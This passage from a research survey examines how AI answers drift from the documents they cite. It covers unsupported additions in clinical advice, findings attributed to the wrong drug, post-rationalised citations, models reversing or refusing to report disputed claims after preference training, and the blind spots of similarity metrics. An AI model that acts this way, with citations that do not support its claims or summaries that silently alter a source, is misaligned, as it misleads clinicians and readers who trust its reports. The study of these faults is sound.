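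The low counts for scope and cause partly reflect the definitions. The judge could record scope inflation only if the quote itself named the narrower group, and a causal upgrade only if the quote described an association. If a model wrote that a drug prevents strokes and attached a quote that didn't mention strokes, the judge recorded an addition. Guidelines are also mostly recommendations, which leave less room for this kind of mistake than reports of individual studies do. That may be why scope inflation looks much rarer here than in summaries of scientific papers.

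The judge was somewhat strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them. In every disagreement, the judge had given the claim less credit than the researcher had. Two other judge models also found far more additions than anything else, but they counted only 22 and 20 strength inflations for Claude Opus 5, compared with the first judge's 40.

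Claude Opus 5 added an unsupported detail to its advice about preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The answer said that the patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk. The attached quote contains the same recommendation, dose and purpose, but no starting time, and the judge marked the claim as partially supported. A nurse following this advice would need to know which week to start the aspirin.

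Sentences that make several points are more likely to fail in this way, and Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences. Just over half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, against 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length explains little of the gap between the models. Among claims of under 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had matched GPT-5.4's mix of lengths and kept its own success rate at each length, about 45% of its quoted claims would have been fully supported instead of 38%, still far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

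### Beyond the quote or beyond the source

The quote does not contain the 12-week start date, but the date could still have come from the guidelines. There are four possibilities, and they call for different verdicts:

- **The date is elsewhere in the cited section.** The model chose too short a quote, and a reader who opens the section can still find the support.
- **The date is in another section that the model read.** The answer is faithful to its documents as a whole, but the citation sends the reader to the wrong place.
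- **The date is in none of the retrieved documents, but it is correct.** The model has gone beyond its sources and happens to be right, probably because of something in its training data.
- **The date is in none of the retrieved documents, and it is wrong.** The model has gone beyond its sources and misled the reader.

Zhang and colleagues checked how often the retrieved sections contained the missing support. For each partially supported claim with an addition, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash every section that the answering model had read and asked it to copy passages that supported the whole claim. A program then confirmed that the passages were genuine. The search found such passages for 316 of the 345 claims from Claude Opus 5, which raised that model's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose to 92.7%. The gap between the two models shrank from more than 38 percentage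 points to less than 8.

So most of what looked like expansion was poor quotation. This was partly because the prompt asked for short quotes, and models did better when the researchers asked for quotes that supported every point. The 85.1% is a little uncertain because it depends on the searching model's judgment that the new passages were sufficient.

Of the 98 claims by Claude Opus 5 that still lacked full support, by the study's count, 54 overstated something in the quote, 31 contained additions that stayed unsupported, and 13 never had a genuine quote. Overstatement was therefore the larger problem once the search had accounted for the poor quotes, and 40 of the 54 cases were strength inflation. Some of the overstated claims may also have support, because the search did not cover them.

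The right text to check a claim against depends on the purpose. A clinician who needs to verify a sentence on the spot needs the quote to support it, and Claude Opus 5 fails that standard most of the time. For judging whether the model departed from its documents, the fair comparison is with everything it received. Checking a claim against anything known to be true measures factual correctness instead. A published rate of unsupported claims means little unless the researchers state which standard they used. In this study, the same 658 sentences have a failure rate of 62.9% or 14.9%, depending on the standard.

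Checking an answer against more of the source can reveal that a claim is unsupported. For example, a guideline may recommend a drug for adults with high cholesterol in the quoted sentence and exclude pregnant women in the next. An answer that recommends the drug to all adults with high cholesterol would pass a check against the quote alone but fail one against the full section.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

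Searching everything that a model read may also turn up a finding about the wrong drug, because a long collection of medical documents contains findings about many similar drugs. In *Deceptive Grounding*, a study from the medical AI company Lunit, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) describe answers that take a real finding about drug Y from a real document and present it as evidence about drug X, the one the user asked about.

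In a benchmark designed to provoke this error, 13 models made it at rates from 8% to 87% under the hardest conditions, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues also examined a deployed system across 740 drug-disease pairs and found a rate of 7.8%. The rate rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because there is less published evidence about them and searches return more about older, related drugs.

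Models fine-tuned on medical or biomedical text made this error at rates of up to 86.7%, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a broader set of medical tasks, where the median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for four medical ones. That comparison counts factual mistakes as well as unsupported claims, and with only four medical models it gives little evidence of why they did worse.

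When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing findings to the wrong drug but made things up instead, replacing one kind of unsubstantiated expansion with another.

According to Caruzzo and colleagues, an answer that attributes a finding about one drug to another can pass every automated check for hallucination, faithfulness and citations, because these checks match the finding without confirming which drug it concerns. Such an answer fails the definition of support that Rashkin and colleagues proposed, since nobody would affirm that "according to this trial, drug X reduced relapses" if the trial tested drug Y. Caruzzo and colleagues propose a separate check that the evidence applies to the drug in question. In their tests, 97.0% of the answers it flagged were faulty, and it caught 98.7% of the faulty answers.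 They write that no existing framework includes such a check, though the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study has a similar instruction to count a claim as unsupported if it reuses the quote's words about a different subject.

The same confusion occurs outside medicine. Leung and colleagues asked the model for the sentences given to two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz. It replied that Ward had received four years and that Ruiz could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days, as if both were part of one case. Ruiz had received five years.

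Models given no documents can produce citations that look much the same to a reader. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt told models to cite an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for every clinical claim. Of the 577 different identifiers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and only 15.3% were clinically relevant. A clinician who looks one up will find a real paper and may not notice that it concerns another disease. The mistake is even easier to miss when the citation is to retrieved evidence about the wrong drug, because that paper also contains the result that the answer reports.

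### When an addition does no harm

Some additions help the reader and mislead nobody. For example, a summary written during Biden's presidency might call him "Joe Biden" where the article says "President Biden", adding a first name that most readers know. Zhang and colleagues left common knowledge out of their list of claims, so such additions cannot explain Claude Opus 5's low score.

Arithmetic is harmless when the source supplies all of the numbers and it is clear how to combine them, as with George Harrison's age on the release date of his album. Leung and colleagues describe two cases where it went wrong. Asked for a company's total liabilities, a model started from $150 million, subtracted sums for an acquisition, a financing and an investment, added one for a restructuring, and arrived at $85 million. The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the documents supports calculating liabilities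 that way, and the model should have answered that the documents did not give the figure. In the other case, the model added two numbers that did not belong together and reported a $50 million fall in a company's liabilities, when the true fall was $30 million.

Definitions are usually safe too, as long as they match the source's use of the term. Suppose a guideline defines high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, and the model explains the term using an older threshold of 140/90. Many doctors would recognize the definition, but it would change which patients the advice covers.

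A valid inference can also draw on several passages. If one document says that every bridge over a river will close for inspection and another says that the minister's bridge crosses that river, the answer can say that the bridge will close. It should cite both documents, since neither supports the conclusion alone. However, a model may wrongly join passages that only share a word. In *FaithBench*, a collection of difficult summaries with human labels, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a text that mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the electronic duo Disclosure and an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on the album.

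An addition can do harm even if it is true, but it seems much safer when it explains a term or an idea than when it supplies a new fact about the person, company or event in question. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) includes a model's summary of a medical consultation in which the patient reports weight gain and infertility, and the doctor diagnoses acanthosis nigricans, a darkening of the skin. The summary adds that this condition is associated with insulin resistance, which is true, although the doctor never said so. It also offers polycystic ovary syndrome, which the consultation never mentions, as an explanation. Both additions are medically plausible, but the first can be read as general background, whereas the second is a new claim about this patient. A clinician who believed it might order hormone tests.

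### How strict to be

The argument for a strict standard is that readers cannot tell a good addition from a bad one. Both appear in the same confident prose, and a nearby citation makes both look supported. A reader who could reliably tell them apart would hardly need the answer. Common knowledge is also hard to define, because it varies with the reader and the date. Bao and colleagues admit that they "chauvinistically" assumed most people in the world know the American president's first name. Clinical and legal work also favours strictness because the user may have chosen a retrieval system precisely to get only what a particular guideline or judgment says.

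Every useful answer requires some inference, however, and Rashkin and colleagues' test explicitly allows some. A rule that penalised every step not stated in the source would reward models for copying sentences from their sources, even when a short explanation would help the reader more. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that medical answers drawn accurately from source documents can still mislead patients. A strict check of each sentence would not catch this, and it might even penalise the added context that could prevent it.

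Some measures are more lenient than they appear. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a tool for checking biomedical answers, defines faithfulness as the share of claims that the evidence entails and the hallucination rate as the share that it contradicts. Most expansions are neither entailed nor contradicted. An answer with six supported claims and four invented but uncontradicted ones would have a faithfulness score of 60% and a hallucination rate of zero, so anyone who looked only at the hallucination rate would miss the expansion.

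Bao and colleagues tried to capture the middle ground with extra labels. Annotators marked text as "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or added something that was neither true nor inferable from it. Text was "benign" if it went beyond the passage but knowledge, common sense or logic supported it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. One benign example is a summary that calls the University of Mississippi's student body diverse when the source gives only the shares of local and minority students and the number of countries represented. "Questionable" covered cases where people might disagree, such as describing a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes as "almost 3 hours".

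The labels are sensible but difficult to apply consistently. The annotators labelled it benign to call *Finding Dory* a film when the source named only its director and screenwriters. Yet when a source reported 77,984 confirmed cases in China and other countries as of 22 February 2020, they marked a summary as unwanted for adding that these were cases of a disease. Most readers would make both inferences without noticing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones, with benign summaries counted as consistent. Even these figures came after the annotators had discussed their differences.

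The choice of standard can also change which model looks best. Bao and colleagues picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so their error rates are much higher than normal. When only unwanted text counted as an error, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries were at fault, which put it fourth of ten models. Adding the questionable and benign cases raised its rate to 84% and dropped it to joint seventh. GPT-4o went from first to second, behind the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A strict standard will raise the error rate more for a model that often adds explanations than for one that sticks to short restatements, even if the explanations are good.

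Later work has tended to set the disputed cases aside. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used the same collection to test an automatic judge called FaithJudge, but left benign and questionable summaries out of its accuracy score because those labels were ambiguous. This is reasonable for comparing judges, but it removes 151 of the 750 summaries, the ones on which a user would most want guidance. When the researchers ran FaithJudge on the excluded summaries, it classified 34 of the 84 benign ones as inconsistent with their source and the other 50 as consistent. Adding "benign" as a possible verdict barely helped, since FaithJudge assigned it to only 10 of the 84.

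## Why models drift from documents they have been given

An answer's wording doesn't show where an unsupported detail came from. For example, the 12-week starting date in Claude Opus 5's advice on aspirin may have come from another part of the guidelines or from the model's training data. To find a cause, researchers have to change something, such as the documents, the prompt or the training, and see whether the answer changes. They have tested some proposed causes this way but have hardly tested others, and much of the work uses small models.

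### Knowledge from training

A model can often answer a question from parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, before it sees any documents. If it writes that answer and then finds a passage to cite, the citation is post-rationalised. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of Germany as an example. A model that already has the answer may cite a document stating that the capital is Berlin without having used it. The citation still supports the claim, so a reader can use it to check the fact. But the same process could lead the model to cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

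Wallat and colleagues looked for this habit in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from its answer that had a citation, added it to a passage that did not support the claim, and asked again. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers", the name of the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage for the actor's name.

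Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but the figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The figure also excludes the roughly one third of cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

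Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence of its answer into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. For example, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited the episode instead.

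| Question set | Sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|
| HAGRID | 14.8% |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control without the planted words. In the main test, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect. The control also showed that another way of measuring the effect was misleading. When the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the rate was 79–90%, but it was 100% without the planted words.

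The main rates are far below 57%, possibly because of the citation format. Command R+ cited three passages for a typical statement, so it could add the altered passage to the others. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. The models and the method of choosing the words also differed. RAGTruth's low rate is harder to explain, since the study used the same model and prompt for all four sets. RAGTruth's passages come from the web rather than Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but the study cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

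Both experiments show that a few matching words can cause a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the altered passage did contain the words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) manipulated the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the parts that control citation. They concluded that the model relies heavily on shortcuts such as matching names when it cites.

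Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models use the passages they are given. In *Cited but Unused*, they replaced a number, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model had used the passages if it gave the false number and relied on memory if it gave the original. Among the cases with a clear result, the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models relied on memory in 1.2%, the largest (14 billion parameters) in 13.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 15.7%.

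In all but the two smallest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same rate as for answers from the passages. None of the citations for answers from memory could support the claim, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 13.2% of the time when it could produce the date without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it could not. This comparison is correlational, because the facts a model has learned may differ from other facts in other ways. Even on facts it had learned, the model followed the altered passages 87% of the time. It relied on memory more often when the false date was further from the true one, in 4.6% of cases when the date was two to five years out and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years out. Rejecting a date that is two centuries out is arguably sensible,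 but the model should not then cite the passage for a different date.

These results are good evidence that a model's memory can override a document. They are weaker evidence that memory fills gaps in documents, the usual explanation for expansion, because the altered passages still contained an answer. When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the evidence about a drug, models invented findings, but those findings need not have come from training. A better test would delete a fact from the documents and check whether models supply it more often when they have already learned it.

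Asking a model which document it used is an unreliable way to find out. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, along with documents on both sides. For 200 questions, Naphade removed one document at a time to see which removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. When asked, the model named that document only 26% of the time. With about nine documents per question, random guessing would have been right about 11% of the time. The test may have been somewhat harsh, because some questions may have had no decisive document to name. Adding all the documents raised the average probability of "yes" only from 68.1% to 68.8%, although shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

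### Pressure to answer

When the documents do not contain an answer, a model can report this or answer anyway, and its instructions can push it towards either. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline Android app that answers questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, using a small Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, and 87 documents of clinical guidance. With the original prompt, the app avoided answering about a third of a set of Kenyan test cases, typically by telling the user to see a doctor. A new prompt reduced these non-answers to 3% of cases and raised the share of key facts included in the answers from 14% to 28%.

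Ren then measured how the new prompt affected faithfulness. Three models answered the same 2,989 questions under both prompts, using relevant guideline passages they were given. One AI system flagged suspect answers, and GPT-5 sorted them by type of fault.

| Model | Flagged refusals, original and new prompt | Unsupported additions, original and new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27 → 7 | 28 → 55 |
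| Gemma 3n E4B | 14 → 103 | 96 → 105 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 → 0 | 59 → 90 |

Ren concludes that the new prompt turned Gemma 4's refusals into unsupported additions. The questions and passages stayed the same, so the prompt very likely caused the increase in additions. But converted refusals do not explain the whole increase. Gemma 4's additions rose by 27, while its flagged refusals fell by only 20. Qwen had almost no refusals to begin with, yet its additions rose by half, and Gemma 3n produced more refusals as well as more additions.

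Besides discouraging refusals, the new prompt identified the reader as a clinician, required concrete treatment advice before any referral, and allowed the model to name standard drugs and doses. That permission alone could have led models to add doses that the passages did not contain. A cleaner experiment would change only the instruction about declining to answer.

Answers can become more helpful without containing more additions. A third prompt, which also set out the steps of a consultation, reduced Qwen's additions to 22, and Qwen's answers to the Kenyan cases contained more of the key facts than under either of the other prompts. Additions were also rare by this count, appearing in 1.8% of Gemma 4's answers under the new prompt. That figure is probably too low, because the system that flagged answers missed some faults. Ren had GPT-5 check small samples of the unflagged answers to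 estimate how many were missed, but distrusts the resulting rates, which were much higher and seemed to reflect a penalty for long answers.

### Training that favours the model's own judgement

After a model learns from a large body of text, developers train it to follow instructions, avoid harm and give answers people prefer. This training could teach it to correct a source when its task is to report what the source says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template to present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other did not.

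The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise each document. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate note of disagreement. Every model was less faithful to claims it would dispute than to claims it agreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap: about 99% of its summaries were faithful for claims it agreed with, compared with 67% for claims it would dispute.

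On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude failed mainly by openly refusing. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, reported the opposite of the source without warning in 47% of cases. On political and moral questions without a settled answer, most models reported both kinds of claim faithfully.

Tulu 3's developers released versions from successive stages of training, which makes it possible to compare the gap between stages. The 70-billion-parameter model had a gap of 4.2 points after learning from example answers and 31.2 points after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

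Zahraei and colleagues then trained their own models to find the cause of the gap. Removing the safety data made summaries of sensitive documents 7.5 points more faithful, but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. It also made summaries of documents with false facts or incorrect mathematics slightly less faithful. Changing the preference pairs to reward faithful summaries of disputed claims cut the gap more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. These experiments show that training causes part of the gap, and that the choice of preferred answers matters more than the safety data alone.

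The main results concern summaries of single documents, not retrieval-grounded answers. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer from the document instead, a gap remained, averaging 30.6 points on sensitive subjects across 19 open models. They did not test answers from several documents. The templates' forceful wording may also have made the failures more severe. Seven models, without reasoning first, summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, but most of these softened the claim and almost none reversed it.

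Inserting "falsely" or appending a correction counts as expansion, but many of these failures are neither expansion nor erosion. Reporting the opposite of a source is contradiction, and changing "confirmed" to "alleges" adds doubt, whereas erosion removes it. The experiment could hardly have detected lost hedges, because the documents stated their claims without any.

Training can also leave drift unchanged if it doesn't reward better sourcing. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planted-word test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly less prone to post-rationalised citations than the original model, and one was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although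 they had been trained to search for evidence.

### Weak use of the evidence

A model can get an answer wrong even when the right passage is in its input. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the internal computations of Llama 3 8B Instruct as it answered questions that required facts from several passages. The model processes text in layers, each of which updates an internal representation of every token. For each answer, the researchers built an attribution graph, whose points are the representations of tokens at different layers and whose links represent the estimated contribution of one representation to another.

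Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. The graphs for correct answers had longer chains of links, more connections and fewer disconnected parts than those for incorrect answers. They also spread influence over many points, while a few points dominated the graphs for incorrect answers.

The researchers also gave the model a mixture of useful and distracting passages. When it answered incorrectly, its early layers had weaker links among the words of the question and stronger links from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues think the model used text that resembled the question before it had properly represented what the question asked. If so, the problem was too much reliance on the retrieved text, not on memory. This could also help explain why models report real findings about the wrong drug,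 although the researchers did not test that.

The graphs show only a correlation, since a harder question could produce both a shorter chain and a wrong answer. To test for a causal effect, Guo and colleagues strengthened the model's attention to the question and weakened its attention to the passages in the early layers. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests that the balance of attention affects accuracy, but the researchers made three adjustments at once and compared the result only with the unaltered model.

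The study also measured whether answers were accurate, not whether the passages supported them. It counted a correct answer from the model's training as right even if the model ignored the passages, and it counted an answer faithfully repeated from a distracting passage as wrong. Weakening attention to the passages could therefore make answers more accurate but less faithful to the passages.

### Compression

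An answer is usually much shorter than the documents behind it, so the model has to leave things out. Attributions and hedges are easy to cut because a sentence without "the minister said" or "may" can still be grammatical and seem to answer the question. This is a plausible explanation for attribution erosion, but it remains a hypothesis for retrieval-grounded answers because the closest experiments involve other tasks.

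Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied the notes that AI agents keep in memory. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and degree of certainty either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed sets of eight notes to a total of 25 or 12 words. Haiku kept a claim and some sign that it was doubtful in 14% of cases with brackets and 30% with labels, and Sonnet did so in 41% and 56%. When Kwon repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims, the difference between brackets and labels was almost the same.

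In some of these losses, the claim disappeared altogether, which is omission rather than erosion. But with a 25-word limit, Haiku also stated 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones.

The experiment shows that the way a note presents its doubt affects whether models keep that doubt when they compress the notes. The difference was small at looser limits, which suggests that lack of space matters too. But Kwon did not test whether models drop hedges more readily than other words of the same length, such as place names. Also, few search answers face limits as tight as 12 words for eight notes.

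*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) gives mixed evidence from Japanese YouTube videos. Summarising the transcripts reduced the overall rate of hedges by cutting conversational ones, although formal hedges became more common. A summary may therefore remove a speaker's hesitations without making the claims much firmer. Erosion can also happen when space isn't limited, since the memory products in Kwon's earlier study turned a single tentative remark into a flat statement.

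### Telling the causes apart

Of the five causes, only compression mainly predicts the erosion of attributions and hedges. The other four mostly predict expansion or misplaced citations, though in different circumstances.

| Proposed cause | What it mainly predicts | What an experiment could change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from training | Added facts, with citations that may not support them | Whether the subject is well known or invented |
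| Pressure to answer | Additions when the documents lack an answer | Only the permission to decline |
| Training that favours the model's judgement | Corrections and comments on disputed claims | Which answers the training rewards |
| Weak use of the evidence | Findings about the wrong person or thing, and misplaced citations | The number of distracting passages |
| Compression | Lost speakers and hedges | Only the length limit |

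These explanations sometimes predict the same error. A model might drop the minister's "may" to save space, or because it learned in training that a well-known bridge was unsafe. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing matching articles about a real bridge and an invented one, then asking for answers of 20 and 100 words. The hedge should disappear more often for the real bridge if memory is responsible, and more often from the shorter answers about either bridge if compression is responsible.

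The same experiment could use both hedged and firm claims, and include some questions the article does not answer. The researchers would need to count lost speakers, lost hedges, bad citations and additions separately, because one change could increase some of these errors and reduce others. For instance, a tight word limit might increase erosion but leave less room for expansion, so a single error rate could show no change.

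## Why word overlap and embedding similarity miss the drift

Counting lost speakers, lost hedges and additions by hand is slow. A computer can compare an answer with its source in a fraction of a second, usually by lexical similarity (how many words the two texts share) or embedding similarity (how close their embeddings lie). Similarity is an unreliable proxy for faithfulness because changing one word can make an answer misreport its source, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word.

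### Counting shared words

The best-known lexical scores were designed for other tasks. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of such metrics by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), traces BLEU to machine translation in 2002 and ROUGE to summarisation in 2004. Both compare a machine's text with a reference text, normally written by a person. Their inventors checked them against human ratings of whole systems, which average over many sentences, so a score can rank systems well and still be unreliable for a single sentence.

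ROUGE-1 counts single words. For an answer A and a source S, the overlap adds up, for every word, the smaller of its counts in the two texts. An answer therefore earns nothing by repeating a word more often than the source does. Three scores follow:

- precision = overlap ÷ number of words in A
- recall = overlap ÷ number of words in S
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that match the source, and recall is the share of the source's words that reappear in the answer. F1 combines them and is low if either is low. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU mainly measures precision, over word sequences of several lengths, and penalises texts shorter than the reference.

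Jaccard similarity ignores repetition. It divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

J(A, S) = |A ∩ S| ÷ |A ∪ S|

### Scoring the bridge by hand

The source about the bridge, "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood", has 11 words, three of which are "the". The eroded answer, "The bridge is unsafe after the flood", has seven words, all of which except "is" appear in the source. The table gives the scores for all three answers, with capitalization ignored and "flood" and "flooding" counted as different words.

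| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eroded | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 0.67 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Expanded | 11/14 = 0.79 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0.88 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 5/12 = 0.42 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0.43 | 3/16 = 0.19 |

The faithful answer ranks last in every column, and three of its five word matches with the source are "the". Counting "flooding" as a match for "flood" would raise its F1 only to 0.52. The faithful answer shares just one pair of adjacent words with the source, "the minister", so its ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the eroded answer and 0.87 for the expanded one.

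No threshold can sort these answers correctly, because any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts both faulty answers. Flagging high scores instead would flag a word-for-word copy of the source, which scores 1.00.

A more elaborate rule with several cut-offs would fail too. Consider three answers that each change one word of the source:

- "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe **following** the flood."
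- "The minister said the bridge **will** be unsafe after the flood."
- "The **mayor** said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood."

The first is faithful, the second has lost its hedge and the third names the wrong speaker. All three have ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 of 10/11, or 0.91. They also have the same ROUGE-2 and Jaccard scores, so no rule based on these scores could tell them apart.

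### A few words decide the claim

These scores give every word the same weight, but some words affect a claim much more than others. A mention of the speaker, a hedge, a negation or a condition such as "if the rain continues" takes only a few words but can decide what the sentence asserts. A paraphrase changes many words without changing the claim.

Averaging also hides short additions, especially in long answers. The words "and will close" reduce the expanded answer's precision from 1.00 to 0.79. Adding the same three words to a 200-word answer copied from the source would mislead the reader about the bridge just as much, but precision would fall only to 200/203, or 0.985, if none of the three words appears in the source.

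Length causes another problem when the source is a full document. A 20-word answer drawn from a 1,000-word article has a recall of at most 2% and an F1 of at most 0.04, however faithful it is. Precision is more useful, but it tends to rise with document length because a longer text contains more words for the answer to match by chance.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a related bias in short question answering, where researchers often treat an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. (ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.) Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. On 200 human-labelled answers, the ROUGE rule had an agreement score of 0.142 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.723 for a language model judge. The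 sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

### Comparing embeddings instead

Embeddings solve much of the paraphrase problem. "Bridge" and "crossing" are different words, but their embeddings are close, so a paraphrase can score well. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, s) = (a · s) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖s‖)

Here a and s are the embedding vectors of the answer and the source. The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

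BERTScore applies the same measure to individual tokens. It finds the most similar source token for each token in the answer, and averages these similarities to get precision. Recall is the same average taken over the source tokens, each matched to its most similar token in the answer, and F1 combines the two as before. The model computes each token's embedding in context, so "bank" by a river has a different embedding from "bank" on a high street.

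BERTScore is still an average, though. Suppose the 11 copied words in the expanded answer match the source at 0.98, and the three added words match only loosely, at 0.70. The precision would be 0.92, so the invented closure would barely lower the score.

The larger problem is that embeddings mostly reflect the topic. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace this to how models learn embeddings. A model infers a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites often appear near the same words. For example, "safe" and "unsafe" both appear near "bridge", "inspection" and "engineer".

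Truong and colleagues used MPNet, a popular embedding model, to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". The denial "Global warming is a hoax" had a higher similarity score (0.81) than the emphatic agreement "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). A sentence saying that there was not enough evidence scored 0.72.

A reversal can be even harder to detect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2025) gives an example sentence of about 40 words on grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave the two versions a similarity of 0.96 with a model called SONAR. Also negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

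Embedding similarity also misses erosion. In Kwon's tests, the flat claim that Alice was an administrator had a similarity of 0.95 to a version that attributed it to someone and 0.91 to a version with "probably", while a plain paraphrase scored 0.90. Kwon's probe showed that the embeddings did contain the hedge, but the similarity score did not reveal it.

Retraining can help with negation. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to move the negated versions away from the originals. The similarity between "real" and "a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, many of which differed by a negation, the model ranked 41% of pairs correctly, up from 8% before retraining. Guessing would get 25%. But its score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

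This training is unlikely to help detect lost hedges and could make them harder to find. It treated a hedged sentence as a match for the original, so it moved the embeddings of "I will probably go to school" and "I will go to school" closer together. That makes sense for a search engine, which should return both, but a check for attribution erosion has to tell them apart.

### When almost everything scores 99%

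Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, show that a high cosine score may mean little. Four open models answered 11,515 questions from Reddit, and the researchers compared each answer with a summary of users' replies. Average cosine similarity was between 99.1% and 99.5% for every model, while BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, was between 0.6% and 7.6%.

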